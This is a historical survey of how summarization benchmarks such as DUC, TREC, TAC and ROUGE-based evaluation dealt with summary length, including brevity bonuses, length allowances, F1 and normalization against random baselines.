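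The original score can favor very short summaries, while the modified score doesn't penalize irrelevant facts in long ones. A summary that said only that Philippine Airlines was $2.1 billion in debt would have a perfect original score (4/4), much like the headline that did so well under the 2002 brevity bonus. Its modified score would be 4/42, or 0.10. Adding six more irrelevant facts to the long summary would lower its original score from 0.66 to 0.59 but leave its modified score at 0.79. The modified score can also exceed 1 in theory, since a summary with all twenty units from the top three tiers would score 50/42. Nenkova and colleagues report that this never happened in practice, even with summaries written by people.

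Neither formula includes the number of words. Under the original score, a system could use 100 words to state six facts without being penalized. Under the modified score, wordiness hurts a system only if there is a word limit, because the extra words leave less room for other facts. Without a limit, the system could keep adding facts in the hope of a match.

DUC first used the pyramid method on a large scale in 2005, computing both the original and the modified scores. According to Nenkova and colleagues, the modified score was less sensitive to annotators' errors, separated systems better and agreed more closely with assessors' ratings of how well each summary responded to the question. The evidence that it was less sensitive to errors is modest. Two annotators independently marked the summaries for six document sets, and the correlation between their modified scores was higher than between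 their original scores in four sets and lower in two. The largest gap was 0.83 against 0.76.

The original score also had a practical drawback, since annotators had to divide all the unmatched text into units. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues (2006) explain in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference* that this became difficult when more than a few words matched nothing in the pyramid. Automatic summaries often contained such text. The 2006 evaluation used only the modified score, which let annotators stop once they had found the matching units. This was fairly safe in DUC because the references and the systems' summaries had the same 250-word limit.

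### From 250 words to 100

DUC had raised the limit to 250 words in 2005, when it changed its task. Systems now had to answer a complex question using 25 to 50 news articles, for instance by explaining an industrial espionage case involving Volkswagen and General Motors. In *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, NIST told participants that it would truncate longer summaries and give no bonus for shorter ones. DUC kept the 250-word limit for its main task in 2006 and 2007.

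In *DUC 2005*, NIST's account of the round, Dang (2007) called 250 words "relatively generous" and concluded that the summaries showed how hard it was for systems to produce fluent text from multiple documents. The extra space probably exposed this difficulty because a longer summary has more places where a sentence from one article has to follow a sentence from another. Dang also found that even the best systems had difficulty picking out sentences relevant to a complex question. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, reports that the best systems' pyramid scores were about half those of people.

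It is less clear whether 250 words made it easier or harder to tell systems apart. Pyramid scores showed few significant differences between systems in 2005. When Passonneau and colleagues analysed 100-word summaries from 2003, they found many more, and a range of scores about twice as wide. This seems to conflict with the 2001 results, in which only the longer summaries separated automatic systems from the baselines. But the 2003 analysis also had seven to ten references per document set, shorter source articles, and annotators with more training and no time limit. In 2006, with the limit still at 250 words, each of the two best systems scored significantly higher than 17 others. Passonneau and colleagues credited better systems and better evaluation procedures, so the scarcity of significant differences in 2005 need not have been due to length.

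Shorter summaries returned with a pilot task described in NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*. Systems had to report only what would be new to a reader who had already seen earlier articles on the topic. These "update" summaries had a limit of 100 words, and NIST again truncated anything longer. The pilot had about ten topics, each with 25 articles in three chronological groups. TAC made updates its main summarization task in 2008, with two groups of articles per topic, and kept the 100-word limit until 2011. NIST scored the content of the summaries with the pyramid method and rated readability and overall responsiveness separately. Dang (2008), in *Overview of the 2008 Text Analysis Conference*, describes overall responsiveness as what the assessor would pay for the summary.

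### A length allowance for each fact

In 2003 NIST added "definition" questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?", to the question-answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), its evaluation series for search technology. For these questions, by contrast, it let systems answer at any length. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the scoring, which NIST had first tested in a pilot with 25 questions and eight sets of answers from six research contractors.

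For each question, an assessor listed relevant facts, called "nuggets", using the question author's definition and all the systems' answers. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital to a good answer, while the others were acceptable but unnecessary. The assessor then checked which nuggets each answer contained.

Recall was the share of the vital nuggets that an answer contained. It could not be the whole score, because a system that returned the entire document collection would have had perfect recall on every question. Measuring precision required counting all the facts in an answer, which assessors in an earlier trial had found unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment from an answer about the actor Christopher Reeve: "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". It is unclear how many facts this contains.

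NIST therefore used length as a rough substitute for precision, an idea that Voorhees traced to DUC. Each nugget in an answer, vital or not, earned an allowance of 100 characters, excluding spaces:

allowance = 100 × number of nuggets found

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance; otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The second expression for precision simplifies to allowance / length, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. The final score combined precision and recall in a version of F1 with adjustable weights:

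F(β) = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary F1. The pilot set it to 5, which puts 25/26 of the weight on recall. Voorhees called the value arbitrary but argued for favouring recall because the assessors had cared most about content and the length-based measure of precision was crude. TREC kept β = 5 in 2003. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) report in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that the organisers later decided this favoured recall too heavily and reduced β to 3 in 2004. Recall still has 9/10 of the weight at that setting.

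Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce the list for the question "What is the Cassini space probe?" It has 16 nuggets, eight of them vital. They also show two sentences that systems copied from news articles. Together these contain five nuggets, three of them vital, in about 400 characters. The allowance is 500 characters, so there is no penalty, even though one sentence mentions Cape Canaveral and the launch date, which were not on the list.

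Suppose one system returns only those two sentences, and a second returns them plus 1,600 characters of copied text that happens to contain three more vital nuggets. The second system's allowance is then 800 characters, and its answer is 2,000 characters long.

| | Two sentences | With 1,600 more characters |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3/8 = 0.375 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.40 |
| F, β = 5 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
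| F, β = 3 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| F, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Most of the added text is useless by NIST's standard, yet it nearly doubles the score at β = 5. Lowering β to 3 hardly changes this. The shorter answer would score higher only if precision and recall had equal weight. The length allowance discouraged systems from returning whole articles that contained few relevant facts, but it still rewarded them for adding a lot of text to include one more vital fact.

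With no limit, answers in the pilot varied greatly in length. The table below gives Voorhees's figures, with scores based on judgments by the assessors who wrote the questions.

| System | Average length (characters) | F, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 |

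The longest answers were on average almost 37 times as long as the shortest. Length alone did not decide the ranking, since System B produced the most text but came sixth, while System G came fourth with answers less than a fifth as long as the leader's. But the ranking depended heavily on β. When Voorhees gave recall less weight, System G rose to first and System B fell to last.

Voorhees had some evidence for the heavier weight on recall. The assessors had rated each answer as a whole before listing any nuggets, and those ratings also put System F first and System A second, with C and H at the bottom. However, the formula for combining the ratings gave content much more emphasis than organization, so their agreement with a score that favoured recall is unsurprising. The ratings also cannot show whether the assessors liked the longer answers for their facts or partly for their length.

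Scores for definition questions were also noisy. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, two systems' scores in 2003 had to differ by 0.1 on a 50-question test before NIST could be 95% confident that the difference was real, and relatively few pairs differed by that much. In the pilot, the systems in third, fourth and fifth place scored less than 0.02 apart, though their average answer lengths ranged from 165 to 534 characters. A small change in the penalty could reorder systems with scores that close.

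NIST kept the formula for several years. Slides by Dang show the same 100-character allowance with β = 3, along with a second version of the score that uses several assessors' judgments instead of one. This "nugget pyramid" was based on an earlier idea that a fact matters more if more people consider it important.

### The opinion pilot of 2008

TAC 2008 used both approaches to length. Alongside the 100-word update task, NIST ran a pilot in which systems summarized opinions from blogs, answering questions such as "Why do people like Trader Joe's?" about an American grocery chain. NIST's *TAC 2008 Opinion Summarization Task Guidelines* (2008) allowed up to 7,000 characters per question, excluding spaces, or roughly 1,200 words at the ratio of characters to words in DUC 2004's limits. Summaries covered one or two questions, so the longest could be about 25 times as long as an update summary.

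The opinion summarization task had no human-written references of a set length. Assessors used lists of nuggets from TAC's question-answering track. NIST's *TAC 2008 Question Answering Track* had adopted the nugget pyramid from TREC for that track. Dang's overview of the conference lists only a form of recall as the measure of content for update summaries. For opinion summaries, it also lists "precision", in quotation marks, and an F score that combines the two.

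The NIST guidelines said that β would probably be lower than in the question-answering track, so that length would matter more. NIST planned to choose the value partly from the assessors' overall responsiveness ratings, which ran from 1 to 10 and covered both content and writing. Using human judgments made this less arbitrary than the choice of 5 in the TREC pilot, but if the assessors tended to favour long summaries, β could reflect that preference. Participants also had to submit their summaries without knowing the value, which could affect how much they should include. In the Cassini example, a system should add the extra 1,600 characters if β is 3 and leave them out if it is 1.

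Dang reported a high correlation between the systems' average F scores and their responsiveness ratings. Some of that agreement may follow from how NIST intended to choose β, so it supports the formula less strongly than a correlation with ratings not used to set β would. Readability was low on average. Dang attributed this to the untidy text of the blogs, from which systems copied sentences. The pilot had no short version of the task, so it could not show whether the generous limit lowered readability further.

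## ROUGE and the dispute over how to count length, 2002–2014

Developers needed a score within minutes for everyday work, and human scoring was too slow. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take over 3,000 hours. Researchers therefore turned to programs that count matching words. These programs needed their own safeguards against length effects, because precision alone favours short texts and recall alone favours long ones.

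### BLEU's brevity penalty

The model for these programs was BLEU, a score for machine translation that IBM researchers published in 2002. Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), give its formula. BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference translations. BLEU combines the precisions for one to four words and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

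BLEU = BP × exp(¼ × Σₙ₌₁⁴ ln pₙ)

BP = 1 if c > r; otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get a perfect score by translating only the words most likely to be correct. If the reference has 20 words and the system returns four consecutive words from it, all four precisions are 1, but the penalty reduces the score to e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. A 10-word translation keeps 37% of its precision score, and an 18-word one keeps 89%. Overlong translations need no separate penalty because each unmatched word already lowers precision.

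The reference length is a sensible target for a translation, which should convey everything in the source. Summaries have no such natural length, so a metric for them needed another standard for what was too short or too long.

### From precision to recall

Lin and Hovy first ran IBM's BLEU program unchanged on the DUC 2001 summaries. With one reference, the rank correlation between BLEU and the assessors' scores was 0.66 for single documents and 0.67 for document sets, and with three references it rose to 0.82 and 0.70. They found this promising but objected that BLEU measured precision, while DUC's coverage was essentially recall. Their own score instead divided the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference.

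They also argued that a shorter summary with equivalent content should get a bonus rather than a brevity penalty, and cited the length-adjusted coverage that NIST had introduced in 2002. But they set the bonus to 1 in all their experiments, so it had no effect and their automatic score made no correction for length.

Counting single words worked better than BLEU's mixture of longer and shorter sequences. With stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") removed, rank correlations with the assessors ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for single words and from 0.55 to 0.88 for the mixture. Lin and Hovy suggested that the mixture gave too much credit for long matches. If a reference mentions the "United States of America", a summary gains more from using the full name than from using "United States", though the shorter name is usually better in a summary. Single-word counting reduces this advantage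 but doesn't remove it, because the full name still matches more words.

Lin developed this approach into ROUGE, whose basic version, ROUGE-N, is the recall of n-grams. Conroy, Schlesinger and O'Leary (2006), in *Topic-Focused Multi-document Summarization Using an Approximate Oracle Score*, write it as

ROUGE-N = Σⱼ Σᵢ min(Xᵢ, Mᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ

Xᵢ is the number of times n-gram i occurs in the system's summary, and Mᵢⱼ is the number of times it occurs in reference j. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. The minimum in the numerator stops a system from gaining by repeating a word more often than the references do.

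The denominator depends only on the references, so adding words to the end of a summary can raise the score but never lower it. In the flood example, the program's 100-word summary matched 45 words of the 100-word reference. Suppose the program appends 500 more words from the article, and the number of matched words rises to 75.

| Words submitted | Matching words | Precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 recall after a cut at 100 words |
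|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 600 | 75 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The last 500 words barely summarize anything, but they raise recall from 0.45 to 0.75, and truncation removes the whole gain. Padding can raise recall without conveying anything, because ROUGE counts stopwords by default. For example, against one of Lin's sample sentences, "police killed the gunman", the word "police" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25, and "police the" has 0.50.

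Lin knew that recall depended on the limit. He defined several other versions of ROUGE as weighted combinations of precision and recall, but for DUC he set the weight so that only recall counted. The program reported only recall until version 1.5. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) explains that recall had been enough because DUC's guidelines limited length. Lin added precision and a combined score, equivalent to F1 by default, for cases where the target length "is not enforced".

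### Agreement with the assessors

Lin tested ROUGE by measuring how closely systems' average scores correlated with their average coverage in DUC 2001, 2002 and 2003. He compared 17 versions of the measure, with one or several references, and with and without stopwords. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with several references and stopwords kept, the correlation for ROUGE-2 was 0.87 in 2001 and 0.99 in 2002. For the ten-word summaries of 2003, the correlation was 0.95 for ROUGE-1 but only 0.76 for ROUGE-2, probably because such short texts contain few word pairs to match.

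Results for document sets were weaker and varied with length. The correlations below also use several references.

| Target length and year | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 without stopwords | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words, 2001 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 50 words, 2002 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 100 words, 2001 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 100 words, 2002 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 100 words, 2003 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
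| 200 words, 2001 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 200 words, 2002 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 400 words, 2001 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

When stopwords were kept, neither ROUGE-1 nor ROUGE-2 had a statistically significant correlation with coverage at 50 words in either year. Removing stopwords raised ROUGE-1's correlation considerably, which suggests that many of its matches in short summaries were on words that carried little content. Lin suspected that the correlations for document sets were lower because the samples were small. Assessors had judged only about 30 summaries per system at each length in 2001 and 2003, compared with 149 to 624 in the single-document tasks.

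Lin calculated each of these correlations among systems with the same target length, so they don't show that ROUGE can compare a 100-word summary with a 200-word one. Coverage was also a poor check on length effects, because it too was a form of recall. Writing more could raise both scores, and the resulting correlation would look like evidence that ROUGE was accurate.

Length may have contributed to the near-perfect results for single documents in 2002. Two entries that year had exceptionally low coverage, and at least one of them apparently consisted of headlines. Any recall score would put such short texts at the bottom, and two extreme values can raise a correlation considerably. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lin reports very similar results for rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values. He attributed the near-perfect results to the 2002 sample being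 twice as large.

The test also depended on coverage being a sound measure, which Nenkova and Passonneau had questioned. Lin defended it in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (2004). In the 2001 data, assessors had been consistent with themselves in about 82% of 5,921 judgments on single documents and 92.4% of 6,963 on document sets. Lin agreed that one set of articles could have several very different but equally valid summaries, but argued that averages over many sets were still stable.

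A length limit kept systems from raising their ROUGE scores by padding, but a high score still did not guarantee a good summary, because a system could choose words to suit the metric. Conroy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between ROUGE-2 and assessors' responsiveness ratings in DUC 2005. They then built 250-word extracts by choosing whole sentences rich in the words that four people had used in their own summaries. On average, these extracts scored higher on ROUGE-2 than the human summaries. The method had access to the references, so it was not a realistic competitor, but it shows that a system could match human vocabulary very well without writing like a person.

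### Bytes, words and other settings

NIST cut summaries at 665 bytes in DUC 2004, but at 100 words in TAC from 2008 to 2011. The two limits allow similar lengths on average, but their effect on a given system depends on the length of its words. About 110 words fit into 665 bytes if they average six bytes each, including the following space, but only 95 fit if they average seven. ROUGE-1 counts each match equally, so a byte limit favours short words. "Of the" takes up seven bytes with its spaces and can produce two matches, whereas "international" takes up 14 and can produce only one. Under a word limit, "international" uses half as much of the allowance as "of the".

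Even a byte limit could mean different things in different versions of ROUGE. Before 2005, the program removed extra whitespace and made other changes to the text before applying the limit. Lin then changed the program to read exactly the number of bytes or words the user requested.

Researchers kept using the DUC 2004 articles long after the campaign, and each group could choose its own ROUGE settings. A group could measure length in bytes or words, keep or remove stopwords, report recall, precision or F1, and apply stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "floods" can match "flooding". Hong, Conroy and colleagues found in *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (2014) that other papers had reported the ROUGE-1 recall of CLASSY 04, the best official entry in DUC 2004, as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%.

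To make comparisons possible, they collected twelve systems' summaries of the same 50 sets of articles and scored them all with the same version of ROUGE and the same settings. They cut every summary at 100 words, applied stemming and kept stopwords. CLASSY 04 then had a ROUGE-1 recall of 37.6%, and the twelve systems ranged from 35.3% to 39.8%. The range of published figures for CLASSY 04 alone was almost twice as wide. The table shows where each published figure would have placed CLASSY 04 among the other eleven systems.

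| ROUGE-1 recall of CLASSY 04 | Place among twelve systems |
|---|---|
| 39.1% | 3rd |
| 38.3% | 6th |
| 37.6% (common settings) | 7th |
| 30.8% | 12th |

The 38.3% figure came from a cut at 665 bytes, also with stemming and with stopwords kept. Measuring the limit in bytes rather than words therefore seems to account for about 0.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.8-point gap between CLASSY 04 and ICSISumm, the fifth-placed system, under the common settings. The much lower 30.8% probably reflects the removal of stopwords, which are easy to match, so the choice between bytes and words was apparently not the largest source of confusion. Hong and colleagues do not, however, trace each figure to a particular setting.

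Sharing the summaries was more useful than publishing another table of scores, because other researchers could add a system and rescore everything with any settings. However, shortening summaries afterward is different from telling developers the limit in advance. CLASSY 04 had produced its summaries for a limit of 665 bytes. If one ran to 108 words, the new 100-word limit removed the last eight, and the system could not choose a shorter sentence instead.

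With the settings fixed, many apparent advances became uncertain. The six systems with the highest ROUGE-2 scores did not differ significantly, and only one newer system scored significantly higher than CLASSY 04 on that measure. The top three systems were within 0.03 percentage points of each other on ROUGE-2, even though each pair shared, on average, less than 15% of the sentences that either system selected. Hong and colleagues concluded that the field needed more sensitive measures of content.

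### Sentence compression without a common limit

Researchers in sentence compression, the task of shortening individual sentences, had a more basic problem. They had no shared task of their own, so no organiser set a length, and each system decided how much to delete. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, in *Evaluating sentence compression* (2011), argued that this made many published comparisons invalid. They measured length by the compression rate:

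compression rate = 100 × words kept / words in the original

A higher compression rate means a longer output. Napoles and colleagues had one leading system shorten 250 sentences at a series of rates, and people rated the results for meaning and grammar on a five-point scale. Both ratings fell steadily as the sentences got shorter. The system might have been bad at making large cuts, so they also shortened 50 sentences by hand. Ratings of the human versions fell too, most steeply below a rate of about 40%. The researchers concluded that a difference of only five percentage points in rate could change a rating by as much as 0.1.

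They then repeated an earlier comparison of Clarke and Lapata's system with McDonald's, this time making Clarke and Lapata's system match the length of McDonald's output.

| Comparison | System | Compression rate | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clarke and Lapata | 78.4% | 3.76 | 3.53 |
| Original | McDonald | 68.5% | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Equal rates | Clarke and Lapata | 64.1% | 3.83 | 3.66 |
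| Equal rates | McDonald | 64.2% | 3.94 | 3.87 |

McDonald's system moved ahead, but the new difference was not statistically significant, so the result casts doubt on the original ranking without showing that McDonald's system is better. It is also unclear whether length alone explains the change. The researchers estimated that a ten-point difference in compression rate could account for about 0.2 rating points, less than the original leads of 0.26 for meaning and 0.36 for grammar. The second evaluation also used different judges, a new sample of 100 sentences and a reimplementation of Clarke and Lapata's system.

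Another example from Napoles and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. Clarke and Lapata tested shortened documents at average compression rates of 65.4% and 60.1%. Napoles and colleagues put the difference at 80 words per document, but the averages they give, 20 sentences of 24 words each, imply only about 25 words. They also cite Cohn and Lapata, who noticed that their system's compression rate was about 15 points higher than McDonald's, lowered it to a similar level, and still scored significantly better on automatic measures.

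Napoles and colleagues proposed that researchers should claim an improvement only if the new system is better at the same compression rate, or at least as good with shorter output. Unlike NIST's brevity bonus, this rule doesn't require deciding how much quality a saved word is worth. But it can't rank two systems when one's output is both longer and better. For such cases, they recommended reporting results at several compression rates, so that others could find one where the lengths matched.

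### What was standard by 2014

By 2014 summarization researchers had good evidence for using ROUGE on news summaries of equal length. In 2012 Owczarzak, Conroy and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were the versions that best reproduced human pyramid and responsiveness scores (*An Assessment of the Accuracy of Automatic Evaluation in Summarization*). Hong and colleagues took their settings from that paper, which favoured ROUGE-2 recall with stemming and stopwords kept.

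The 100-word length was still a convention. NIST had listed it among its targets for 2001, and later campaigns and the shared repository kept it, but none of the correlation studies showed that it was the best length for readers or for telling systems apart. Whether researchers counted bytes or words also depended on which campaign they followed. For texts with no limit, Lin's program offered F1. But Lin had run his comparison with DUC's assessors on version 1.2.1, which reported only recall, so the correlations that established ROUGE provided no evidence about F1.

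## Automatic metrics after target lengths were dropped, 2015–2025

After 2015 most researchers stopped giving summarizers a target length. They trained neural networks on large collections of news articles paired with summaries, and the networks learned from these examples how much to write. Researchers also switched from measuring recall at a fixed length to scoring the full output with F1. But F1 also depends on length, and from 2018 several groups proposed remedies.

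### From a fixed length to a learned one

Early neural summarizers still wrote to a fixed length. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) trained a network on about four million news headlines from the Gigaword collection, each paired with the first sentence of its article. They assumed that the length of each summary was fixed before the system generated it. On the DUC 2004 articles, they kept NIST's practice of cutting summaries off at 75 characters because it made recall "unbiased to length". The Gigaword headlines had no official limit, so they tuned the systems to match the average headline length of roughly eight words.

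A network can write summaries without a set length if its vocabulary includes an end-of-summary marker. It writes one word at a time until it produces the marker. It learns when to stop from its training examples, so its summaries tend to be about as long as the ones in those examples. The models in Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, wrote headlines that averaged 7.8 to 8.3 words without any tuning for length, compared with 8.7 for the real headlines.

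DUC's scoring did not suit such models. An eight-word headline leaves much of a 75-character limit unused, and recall does not reward stopping early. When Nallapati and colleagues tested their models on DUC articles, they therefore blocked the end marker and made every summary exactly 30 words long, far over the limit. Only the first 75 characters were scored, so the results did not reflect the model's ability to stop at the right point.

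For Gigaword, Nallapati and colleagues used F1 on the full output. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) traces this practice to a 2016 paper by Chopra, Auli and Rush, who considered F1 "more balanced" and abandoned truncation. Nallapati and colleagues' own reasons were that length limits differed between datasets, which made results hard to compare, and that recall without a limit unfairly favoured long summaries. They argued that F1 solved both problems because it "can penalize longer summaries" without imposing a limit. But F1 penalizes a longer summary only if few enough of the extra words match the reference, as the flood example showed.

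The same paper introduced a dataset that many later papers used. News stories on the CNN and Daily Mail websites came with short bullet points written by people, and Nallapati and colleagues joined each story's bullets into a reference summary. The articles averaged 766 words and the summaries 53.

For a while, papers mixed the old and new measures. In *SummaRuNNer*, Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016) tested a network that selects whole sentences, using the same measure as earlier work on each dataset. On Daily Mail articles, SummaRuNNer had a ROUGE-1 recall of 26.2% at 75 bytes, clearly ahead of Cheng and Lapata's network at 22.7%. At 275 bytes, the two were level (42.0% and 42.2%). The researchers concluded that their system was better at choosing the best sentence than at choosing the ones after it.

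The SummaRuNNer paper used F1 on the full output to compare its system with the earlier network that wrote its own sentences, because such networks "can learn when to stop". SummaRuNNer itself had not learned when to stop. It always took its three highest-scoring sentences, which gave it high recall and low precision. Its F1 was 39.6%, compared with 35.4% for the earlier network and 39.2% for a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Readers could not tell from one F1 score per system whether the ranking would change at another length, as it had between 75 and 275 bytes.

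### How F1 rises and falls with length

In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) observed that most later papers had adopted F1 without discussing it. To test the assumption that F1 accounts for length, they had each system generate summaries of many lengths, so that differences in technique could not explain any change in the scores.

Sun and colleagues ran four systems on the CNN/Daily Mail test articles. Three were simple. One copied the article's opening sentences, one chose sentences at random, and TextRank chose the sentences most central to the article's content. These three produced summaries at limits from 50 to 300 words, in steps of 20. The fourth was the Pointer-Generator, a neural network that can copy words from the article as well as choose them from its vocabulary. Sun and colleagues controlled the length of its summaries by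 setting a minimum and maximum number of words, up to 150.

As expected, recall rose with summary length and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, and no system gained from writing more than 100 words. Most neural systems of the time wrote summaries shorter than that, in the range where the systems' curves overlapped and crossed, so a difference in length could decide which of two systems scored higher.

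F1 kept rising as summaries grew well past the references' average length of 53 words. By the rule from the flood example, new words raise an F1 of 0.30 as long as more than 15% of them match, and many of the matches are stopwords.

Newer metrics compare meaning instead of counting shared words, so Sun and colleagues also compared numerical representations of the meaning of the copied openings and the references. With all five methods they tried, similarity rose as the openings grew to about 100 words, then levelled off or fell slightly. Switching to metrics based on meaning would therefore not have removed the problem.

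### Dividing by a random summarizer's score

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues proposed comparing each system with random sentences of the same average length:

normalized score = F1 of the system / F1 of random selection at the same average length

They averaged the random score over ten runs and interpolated between the tested lengths. A normalized score of 1.30 means the system's F1 is 30% higher than random selection's. They rejected dividing by length, because F1 does not rise linearly with length. They also rejected a penalty like BLEU's, which would treat the reference's length as ideal.

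Two versions of TextRank, one limited to 50 words and the other to 70, show how the method works.

| | TextRank, limit 50 | TextRank, limit 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 50 | 71 |
| F1 | 0.345 | 0.363 |
| F1 of random selection at that length | 0.259 | 0.288 |
| Normalized score | 0.345/0.259 = 1.33 | 0.363/0.288 = 1.26 |

The longer version of TextRank has the higher F1. But the additional 21 words raised F1 by 0.029 for random selection and only 0.018 for TextRank, so the shorter version scores higher after normalization.

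Sun and colleagues rescored 16 systems whose summaries averaged 43 to 85 words. Random selection alone gained more than five F1 points across this range. The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Average length | F1 (place) | Normalized score (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, Transformer version | 53 | 0.410 (2nd) | 1.541 (1st) |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 (1st) | 1.517 (2nd) |
| Latent model with compression | 43 | 0.362 (joint 13th) | 1.473 (3rd) |
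| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 (5th) | 1.403 (5th) |
| Latent model, full sentences | 82 | 0.409 (3rd) | 1.384 (6th) |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 (4th) | 1.351 (11th) |

Normalization most changed the standing of the baseline that takes the first three sentences. Many papers had reported neural networks that failed to beat it on ROUGE, but it also produced the longest summaries of the 16 systems. After normalization, it fell behind the Pointer-Generator with coverage, a version trained to avoid repeating itself. The latent model selects sentences, and a second version also shortens them. On F1, shortening appeared to do serious damage, but on the normalized scores the second version came out ahead. The bottom-up systems, which first identify the words worth copying, stayed in the top two places, and the latent model with full sentences still beat the three-sentence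 baseline.

The TextRank example also shows a weakness in the correction. Both versions choose sentences by the same method, so a score that measured only the quality of that method should rate them about equally. The longer version led by 5% in F1, but the shorter one led by 6% after the correction. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short summaries can more easily beat random selection by a wide margin. This may also explain some of the compressed system's rise to third place, since its summaries were the shortest of all.

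Across the 16 systems, however, normalization reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.50 for F1 to 0.21. When the random baseline instead cut its last sentence to fit the exact length, the correlation was −0.12. The top three systems were the same under both baselines, though the two bottom-up systems swapped places.

### What readers thought of longer summaries

Sun and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on six qualities, from 1 to 7. Systems that wrote longer summaries generally received higher ratings. The correlation between a system's average length and its rating for informativeness was 0.96. Correlations with the other qualities were weaker and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only six systems.

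In a second experiment, the workers rated article openings of four lengths against a reference summary. A higher verbosity rating means they found the text less wordy.

| Maximum length | Average length | Informativeness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Sun and colleagues concluded that people prefer short summaries in terms of verbosity but consider longer ones better overall. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Informativeness rose with each increase in length, while the verbosity ratings fluctuated within 0.26 points. In the first experiment, systems with longer summaries even tended to receive better verbosity ratings. The workers did not give an overall rating, so "better overall" is an inference from their ratings of separate qualities.

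Sun and colleagues' attempt to normalize the human ratings was less convincing. They divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating for an article opening of the same length, which moved the system with the shortest summaries from last place to first. But the baseline of the first three sentences scored only 0.67, when it should have scored about 1 because it is itself an article opening. The workers had judged summaries against the article in the first experiment and against a reference in the second, so the two sets of ratings were not comparable.

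### Comparing systems at chosen lengths

Comparing systems only with others of similar output length avoids the need for a formula to correct for length. Schumann and colleagues proposed this for headline generation after finding that length alone could raise ROUGE F1. The usual baseline on Gigaword copied the first eight words of a sentence, since reference headlines have about eight words. Copying about 18 words instead raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points.

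Two published systems that learned to summarize without example summaries had F1 scores of 23.2 and 24.7. Earlier papers had reported this as an improvement over the eight-word baseline, which scored 21.4, but both systems wrote about 15 words per headline. Schumann and colleagues cast doubt on the improvement by comparing the systems with a baseline of about the same length, which copied the first half of the sentence and scored 25.0, higher than either system.

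They sorted systems into three brackets by output length: about eight words, about ten words, and half the length of the source sentence. Their system searches for the best set of words of a given size, so they could run it in all three brackets, and it scored higher than the copying baseline in each.

Systems in the same bracket can still differ in average length, and even small differences matter for texts this short. In the ten-word bracket, one rival system averaged 10.8 words with an F1 of 27.3, and another averaged 9.3 words with 26.5. Between the eight-word and ten-word brackets, the copying baseline gained about 0.9 points per word, and a version of Schumann and colleagues' system gained about 0.6. At either rate, the extra 1.5 words could account for the whole gap between the two rivals. Comparing systems within brackets also doesn't show whether a good eight-word headline is better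 than a good 15-word one.

Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, wanted every system to write summaries of several lengths. They had found that the choice of length mattered more than DUC's organisers had suggested. In the 2001 results, the rank correlation between the human scores at 50 and 400 words was only 0.61, and the system that came first at 50 words came sixth at 200 and 400.

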